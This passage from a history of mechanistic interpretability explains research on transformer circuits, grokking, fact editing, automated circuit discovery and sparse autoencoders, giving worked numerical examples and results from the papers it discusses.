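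GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name to the other one in 99.3 percent of the 100,000 sentences the team generated from 15 templates. The logit of the correct name was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the other.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching, which extends the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used on gender bias:

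1. Run the model on a sentence, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer.
2. Take one head and replace what it sends directly to the output with its value from the second run.
3. Repeat this for every head and see which replacements change the logit difference most.
4. Treat those heads as the new target, and look for the earlier heads that influence them.

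The first pass found three heads in late layers that attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy the name into the prediction. The team named them name movers. The second pass looked for whatever made the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", and found four earlier heads. When the team replaced what these four sent to the name movers, the name movers paid more attention to "John". A third pass showed how those four get their information. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

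| Class | Where it acts | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the word before "went" is "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Use the previous-token heads' record to give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | "to" | Read the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
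| Name movers | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The signal contains both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, but the position had the larger effect. The team was surprised that induction heads supply this position signal, because Anthropic had described them as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The researchers did not work out how the induction heads do this. They could also only guess why the model has heads that lower the right answer's score, suggesting that these heads limit the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

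### How well the circuit explains the model

The team tested faithfulness by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with unrelated names. With the MLPs left intact, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 87 percent therefore measures how well the team chose the heads, and the MLPs' contribution remained unexplained.

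A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that the model uses. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts. Backup heads complicate ablation generally, since the network that remains may work differently from the original.

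Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed about equally well. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or a whole class. But when they searched step by step for sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found some that left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart, most of the full model's original 3.56. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their main circuit, although it did worse on the easier completeness tests. Faithfulness alone is thus a poor way to choose between two circuits.

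The explanation did make a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the correct name should confuse it. When the team inserted "Mary had a good day" after the two names were introduced and before John gives something away, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 percent of cases. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in 0.4 percent. The researchers admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

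### A transformer that adds by rotation

Neel Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently when he reverse engineered a network in much greater detail. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer trained on modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 on reaching a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The fixed number was 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

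The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the unseen pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it "grokking".

Nanda found that the network places numbers on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, where

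w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number that the network settles on in training. Counting up by 113 goes around the circle exactly k times, so 120 and 7 land on the same point. To add a and b, the network has to find the point at angle w(a + b). Its attention heads and MLP do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

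The last set of weights then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1, the highest a cosine can be, only when c is the right answer.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the correct answer, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998 because eight steps make almost exactly one full turn. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five counted equally, 7 would total 5 and 15 would total about 1.4, mainly because 15 scores −0.99 when k = 35.

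The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to one value of k, and replacing their activations with the matching formula raised the loss by only 3 percent. Removing any of the five frequencies (the values of k) from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest was noise. The researchers could also check every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model.

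### Measuring progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are missing, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Together the measures divided training into three phases:

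1. **Memorization**, up to about 1,400 passes. The network learned the training pairs by heart, and taking away the key frequencies did no harm.
2. **Circuit formation**, from 1,400 to 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs stayed flat.
3. **Cleanup**, from 9,400 to 14,000. The network dropped its memorized answers, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell.

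So the network had built the general method well before its test results improved. Weight decay, the constant shrinking of weights that Hinton had used in 1986, probably caused the cleanup. The circular method needs smaller weights than a memorized table does, so the shrinking favors it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok.

The researchers hoped that such measures could warn of sudden new abilities in large models. But they computed theirs using the frequencies of the finished network, so the measures work only in hindsight, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come. The algorithm a network learns also depends on how it is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

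### Locating a fact and editing it

A separate line of work asked where a language model keeps facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the form of activation patching that many newcomers learned first. It compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
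2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting lists for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject, in a middle layer, recovered as much as 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up what the model knows about a subject when it reaches the end of the name, and that later attention heads carry the result to the end of the sentence. This fits Geva and colleagues' earlier description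 of MLPs as key-value memories.

They tested the idea by changing a fact, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took k, the MLP's usual activations at the end of the name, and searched for an output v that would make the model say "Paris". They then changed the output weights of one MLP so that, for any activations x,

new output for x = old output for x + (v − old output for k) × overlap of x with k

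The overlap is 1 for k itself and close to 0 for unrelated subjects, so other facts should change little. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the layer held it before the edit. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. A year later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where edits work.

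### Automating the search for circuits

Finding circuits in 2022 took a great deal of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several teams had followed the same routine. Each team chose a behavior and prompts that produced it, decided which parts of the model to treat as units, and then patched repeatedly to discard the connections that did not matter. Conmy had worked on the indirect-object circuit, and he and his colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC.

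ACDC starts at the output and works backward through the model. It replaces the value passing along each connection with the value from a different prompt, then measures how much the model's predictions change from the original ones. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, had its clearest success on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. An earlier team had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in that team's circuit.

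ACDC's results varied a lot with its settings. On two tiny transformers whose algorithms the researchers knew in advance, it did badly when it replaced activations with those from other prompts and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the indirect-object task, it tended to miss the negative name movers because they hurt the model's performance and the search favors parts that help. The team could grade ACDC only against circuits that people had identified, which may contain mistakes. ACDC outputs a diagram of connections, so a researcher must still work out what each part does.

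### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI continued to work on interpretability after Olah's departure, and tried to automate the work of explaining what neurons do. Nick Cammarata, who had sorted hundreds of image patches by hand to test a single curve detector, had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., May 2023) applied this idea to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata and Gabriel Goh were the paper's two authors from the old Clarity team. William Saunders and Jeff Wu led the project, which was part of OpenAI's effort to have AI systems do some AI safety research.

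The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. InfoQ (2023) gives the example "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community".
2. **Simulate.** Given only this description, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text.
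3. **Score.** The program compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four words are 0, 8, 0 and 1. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 9, 0 and 0 from a description of the neuron, the description gets a high score. If the description is too broad and GPT-4 predicts 7, 9, 8 and 6, it gets a low score. This scoring did not depend on a researcher's judgment, so the team could examine a whole model.

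Most of the scores were low. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, about one in 300, and said that most of these were "not very interesting". Scores were lower for larger models, perhaps because later layers are harder to explain.

This result may mean that the neurons have no short description, because they are polysemantic or respond to something people have no word for, or that GPT-4 was a poor explainer. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4 fell short, since people wrote better explanations and scores rose with more capable explainers. Scores also rose when the team trained models with a different activation function, an approach that recalls Anthropic's softmax linear units. This suggests that the neurons themselves were part of the problem.

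Even a high score showed only that a description matched a neuron's activations on some text, not how the neuron affected the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods and might be either preparing the model for a capital letter or counting sentences.

The team behind this work no longer existed by December 2024, when Atkinson and Feucht (2024) called it "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes.

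### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was also taking shape. Three of its researchers had helped to build Tracr, a tool that turns a known algorithm into the weights of a tiny transformer, giving researchers test cases with known answers. ACDC's two tiny transformers were made with Tracr. Nanda had joined the team by July 2023. That month, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied existing methods to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 heads in GPT-2 Small.

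The researchers chose multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. To answer one, a model must know which answer is right and also give its letter. Guessing would get 25 percent. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights got 32 percent when scored on the text of the answers, but only 26 percent on the letters. The 70-billion model got 68 percent on the letters. The researchers studied only how this larger model turns an answer it has already chosen into a letter, not how it knows the answer.

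The methods worked on a model of this size. The team calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's score, and 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of these 45 from a run on another question was enough to make the model mostly give that question's answer. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Other heads first bring information about the answer's text to the end of the prompt, which directs the attention of the correct letter heads.

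What the correct letter heads look for was harder to say. The team found that the queries and keys of these heads needed only three directions to tell the letters apart, and guessed that these directions stood for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. They tested the guess by altering the questions:

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers | Explanation still worked |
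| Random capitals such as O, E, B, P in place of A, B, C, D | Patching the three directions recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 in place of letters | Chinchilla did the task badly, and the heads seemed to play no part |

The heads represent position in a list in a way that is partly general and partly specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to summarize a head, but warned that its variable names were only approximately right. They had no satisfying explanation of why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched. They also treated each MLP layer as a single block, which hides which neurons are active and what each one does, so they recommended that future work use neurons or groups of neurons.

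### Fact Finding

The team followed that advice in its next large project. In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain, at the level of neurons, how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls facts about which sports athletes play. Meng and colleagues had traced this lookup to the middle MLPs but had not explained how those layers perform it.

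In the first stage, Google DeepMind succeeded in reducing the recall of sports for athletes with two-token names to a simplified model of five MLP layers, 2 to 6, which takes in the name's tokens and outputs the sport. But the team could not turn the neurons in those layers into a readable algorithm, and the project ended without a general theory of how models look up facts. Even neurons that seemed to have a clear role did more than one thing. For example, a "baseball" neuron also counted against football.

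The fourth article in the series considered whether such an algorithm could exist. In modular addition, a rule connects the inputs to the answer, and the network's intermediate steps make sense because they are steps in that rule. No rule connects most athletes' names to their sports, so the model has to memorize each pair. Google DeepMind argued that this limits what kinds of explanation are possible, and that the best account of the neurons may be little more than the list of names and sports. If so, the difficulty comes from the task, and finer units would not remove it. Lookup was also only part of recall. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) later found several independent mechanisms that each add to the score of the right answer.

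### Why researchers looked for new units

Researchers described these circuits in terms of whole attention heads and MLP layers. These units were convenient because a researcher can replace a head's output with a line or two of code, but the transformer's designers had not divided the model by meaning. An induction head that copied words in one text supplied position information in the indirect-object circuit, and a correct letter head mixed a general signal with a narrow one. A description of a head that was accurate for one set of prompts could therefore fail on another, and researchers had no way to separate the signals inside the head.

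Neurons were the obvious smaller unit, but many were hard to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds only to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases, and OpenAI's scores suggested that most neurons had no simple description. If superposition was the cause, researchers had to look for directions instead. In modular addition, they could find the right directions because they recognized sines and cosines. They had no such mathematics to guide them for language, so they needed a method that would find the directions from the activations alone.

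Anthropic had published such a method, the sparse autoencoder, in October 2023, two months before *Fact Finding* appeared. The failure to explain athletes' names neuron by neuron therefore strengthened a case against neurons as the units of analysis that others had already acted on. The case was not conclusive, since low scores from GPT-4 could have come from poor explanations as well as poor units. Arora, Wu and colleagues reopened the question in 2026 when they reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders.

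## Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, researchers need a way to find the features' directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a dictionary of directions from a model's own activations. In 1996, Olshausen and Field had learned a similar dictionary from patches of photographs.

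### How the method works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save one layer's activations for every token. Call the list of activations for one token x. The autoencoder first encodes x, computing one number for each dictionary entry:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

A sparse autoencoder's encoder subtracts a learned list of numbers b from the model's activations, multiplies the result by a table of weights W with one row per dictionary entry, and adds a learned constant c for each entry. Researchers call the entries SAE features, and the numbers in the encoder's output, f, are their activations.

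The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x from the entries that are active. Each entry has a direction d, which is a list as long as x:

reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty. It increases the loss for every active entry, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few entries.

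Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries. Let b be (2, 1), let c be −0.1 for every entry, and let each row of W equal the entry's direction. If the activations x are (0.8, 2.6), then x − b is (−1.2, 1.6), and the encoder gives:

| Entry | Direction | Weighted sum | Sum after adding c | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
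| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.56 | −0.66 | 0 |

Only entry 2 is active. The reconstruction is (2, 1) + 1.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.86, 2.52), and its squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.19, so the total loss is 0.20. Three directions fit in two dimensions here because only one is active at a time.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports how sparsity and accuracy varied with λ for a dictionary of 131,072 entries applied to the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The last column compares the harm from substituting the reconstruction to the harm from removing the MLP's contribution. A score of 100 percent would mean the substitution did no harm.

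| λ | Average number of active entries per token | Share of the MLP's benefit that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 39 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 91.4% |

The entries in the autoencoder's dictionary are numbered but not labeled. To label one, a researcher reads pieces of text that activate it, looks for what they have in common, and checks which next tokens the entry makes more likely. Researchers can also have a language model write the description and score it, as OpenAI did for neurons in 2023. Each label is therefore a hypothesis, and a dictionary may contain millions that nobody has checked by hand.

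### The proposal of December 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed the method in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which the London AI safety company Conjecture published a few months after Anthropic's toy models of superposition. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder would find the true features or just some other set of directions that gave a low loss, so they made artificial activations from directions they had chosen. There were twice as many directions as dimensions, and only a few were active at once. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

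The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times too large, which slightly surprised the researchers. The sparsity penalty had to be within a certain range, but the highest value that worked was nearly ten times the lowest.

The researchers next tried the method on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model, with less success. A language model's true features are unknown, so they had devised indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. For example, two dictionaries that are both large enough should contain the same directions. On the language model's activations, the dictionaries often differed considerably, and the other signs were also unclear. The researchers found very weak evidence that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, stored more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of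 the largest models might cost more than training them.

Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. But the report let others start quickly, as intended. Two groups took up the method in 2023.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) first circulated in September 2023. The group, supervised by Sharkey, trained autoencoders on a language model's activations and used OpenAI's automated procedure to score how interpretable the resulting dictionary entries were. On average, the entries scored higher than neurons and than directions from other ways of splitting up activations. The group also returned to the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. Using dictionary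 entries, they could pinpoint what a model used for the task more precisely than with the other methods. They claimed to have shown that a scalable, unsupervised method could resolve superposition in language models.

### Towards Monosemanticity

The other group, at Anthropic, published its results in October 2023. Anthropic had first hoped to build models without superposition, and the softmax linear unit was one attempt. Bricken and colleagues concluded from further experiments that this could not work, because neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. In their example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and the input always contains exactly one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for the first feature alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss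 is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features.

So the team looked for features after training instead. They chose the simplest language model they did not understand, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The autoencoders' dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 entries, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096.

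*Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder to learn the dictionary, rather than a more powerful algorithm, out of concern that a more powerful one would recover information the model itself could not read. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers.

One dictionary entry responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers switched the entry off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed it at its highest value, the model wrote Arabic script after a list of numbers. No neuron matched the entry. The one with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with little Arabic among them. A second transformer, trained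 from different random weights, had a dictionary entry whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic entry in the first. The researchers picked this entry and three others because a computer can easily recognize the text they respond to, so these cases are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

To judge the typical entry, the team used a blind test in which one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated samples from 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activations, weak as well as strong, to avoid the mistake in Anthropic's earlier study. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron represented. The median for dictionary entries was 12, and anything scoring over 8 seemed quite interpretable. In a second test, Anthropic's language model, Claude, used a description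 of an entry or neuron to predict which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for entries and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

When the team substituted the reconstruction for the MLP's activations, the model kept only 79 percent of the benefit it gets from the MLP. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 percent, but the researchers expected that recovering the rest would take more and more entries. They also warned that not all of the entries behind these percentages were interpretable.

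The second finding was that the number of entries for a subject depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 entries, one responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The team called this division into several entries feature splitting. They suggested that a small dictionary summarizes a larger set of true features, in which case the exact size would matter less. A skeptic could take the splitting as a sign that the method divides activations as finely as its settings allow.

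The researchers took no position on whether a network is made of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description. They checked whether the entries reflected only patterns in the text and nothing about the model. When they randomly shuffled the transformer's weights, most entries responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), however, found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models.

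### Thirty-four million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Under the original penalty, an autoencoder could also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving an entry's activation and doubling the length of its direction. Anthropic had prevented this in 2023 by fixing every direction's length at 1. In early 2024 the team let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. They considered this the most important of several changes that let them train dictionaries with millions of entries.

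In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the new procedure to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the residual stream halfway through the network, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and together these entries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

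Many features were much more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One feature responds to mistakes in code, such as a misspelled variable name, a division by zero or a call with invalid input, in more than one programming language. It does not respond to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered it while the model read code with a mistake, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

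The best-known feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature's activation to 10 times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude altered in this way, which made the research widely known.

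The demonstration shows that the direction can cause behavior that fits its label. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in normal use, since the model never produces activations that high. A preliminary experiment on a four-layer model addressed this by setting activations to zero or doubling them, which kept them in a more ordinary range. These changes affected the model's predictions more than expected by chance.

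The team also tested whether the entries simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82 percent of a random sample of entries, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. Automated scoring again rated entries as more interpretable than neurons.

Much of the dictionary was unused. An entry that is never active gets no corrections in training, because the ReLU gives zero whether or not its weights change slightly, so it tends to stay inactive. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens:

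| Dictionary | Dead entries | Entries left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name many streets in them, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. A dictionary with N live entries was more likely than not to include a concept that occurred about once in N tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live entries. The reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no entry of its own, since entries for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

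Entries also continued to split in larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

Templeton and colleagues listed the lack of a way to judge success among their most serious problems. They could measure reconstruction error and sparsity and train to improve both, but their goal was interpretability, and they had no principled way to decide how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. They also reported features for deception, bias and dangerous content, but cautioned against reading too much into them, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

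### TopK and JumpReLU

The sparsity penalty penalizes large activations as well as numerous ones, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by underestimating how strongly a feature is present. Researchers call this shrinkage. A reader of Conjecture's report gave an example. Suppose an autoencoder with one entry has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer. An answer of 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, the lowest possible loss. In April 2024 Anthropic still listed shrinkage as a problem to solve.

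Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used an older rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest sums for each token and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the sums are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the activations are 3, 1.2, 0 and 0. Without a penalty, the 3 is not pushed downward, and researchers can choose the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of nonzero activations, however simple or complicated it is.

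With this rule and other changes that kept entries from becoming inactive, the team trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's text predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI also said that many entries were hard to interpret and that capturing all of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of entries.

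Google DeepMind worked on a related problem. An encoder has to decide whether a feature is present and also how strongly. With an ordinary ReLU, interference from other features can leave a small positive sum when the feature is absent. The autoencoder can suppress such false alarms by lowering the constant c, but that lowers every true activation too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separated the two decisions with a rule called JumpReLU. It gives each entry a learned threshold and leaves any sum above the threshold unchanged:

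| Sum before the rule | ReLU with c lowered by 0.5 | JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (interference) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 (feature present) | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The JumpReLU team also replaced the penalty on the size of activations with one on the number of active entries, so large activations were penalized no more than small ones. This number changes in jumps, so ordinary training has no gradient to follow, and the team had to estimate one near each threshold. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active entries vary from token to token.

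In August 2024 Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million entries in total. They cover every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, including the outputs of the attention heads and the MLPs, and selected layers of the largest. Few university groups could have afforded to train so many. Google DeepMind wanted to let outside researchers study circuits that run through a whole model, which they can't do with a dictionary for only one layer.

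### From dictionary entries to circuits

A dictionary describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computes or uses them. As a first step, the Anthropic team measured which entries affected a prediction. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels` and compared the scores of "sad" and "happy". Two entries had the largest effect, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness entry was active on "John feels", so the model had partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer.

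Switching entries off one at a time is slow, so the team also estimated each effect from how much a tiny change in the activation would change the score. These estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues used this kind of estimate to build whole circuits. They trained dictionaries on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of a six-layer model with 70 million weights. For a chosen behavior, they estimated the effect of every entry and every connection between entries, and kept those with effects above a threshold. Human raters found the entries in these circuits much more interpretable than neurons. Removing a few entries could destroy the model's ability to do the task, and removing entries from a circuit could also reduce a model's bias.

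Their circuits include a part for each dictionary's reconstruction error. This makes the account complete, but the errors are long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. As Anthropic pointed out, a dictionary with no entries would give a very sparse circuit made only of errors.

MLPs posed a further difficulty. A dictionary entry usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own activation rule, so the effect of an entry before the MLP on an entry after it depends on the input. A researcher might find that an entry for Polish surnames activates a certain later entry on one prompt, but still not know whether it always does, or whether English surnames do the same.

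A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It has the same encoder and dictionary as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

loss = squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Others had suggested the idea, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), developed it. Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct influence of an entry in one layer on an entry in a later layer is a simple product:

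influence = activation of the earlier entry × overlap of its direction with the later entry's encoder weights

If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the later entry's weights are (1, 0.5), the overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. An activation of 3 then adds 3 to the later entry's sum, and an activation of 0.5 adds 0.5. The overlap depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model. The same calculation shows which words in the vocabulary feed an entry directly. For one entry in GPT-2 Small, the top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings, many of them Polish.

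Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether a transcoder's entries were harder to interpret than a sparse autoencoder's. They trained both on the same layer of a model with 410 million weights, mixed 50 random entries from each, and judged every entry without knowing its origin. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder's entries and 38 of the autoencoder's. Transcoders also balanced sparsity and accuracy at least as well as autoencoders in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The comparison may have slightly favored transcoders, because the team chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by testing transcoders and then used it for both.

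Transcoders left the attention heads unchanged. The method can trace an entry's influence through a head, but it takes the head's attention shares as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. Anthropic's later cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to several layers at once, had the same limitation.

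## How the field spread beyond the first laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained the largest dictionaries, but by 2024 many people doing mechanistic interpretability had never worked at any of them. They had entered the field through grants, free software and training programs, and venture capital came later.

### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

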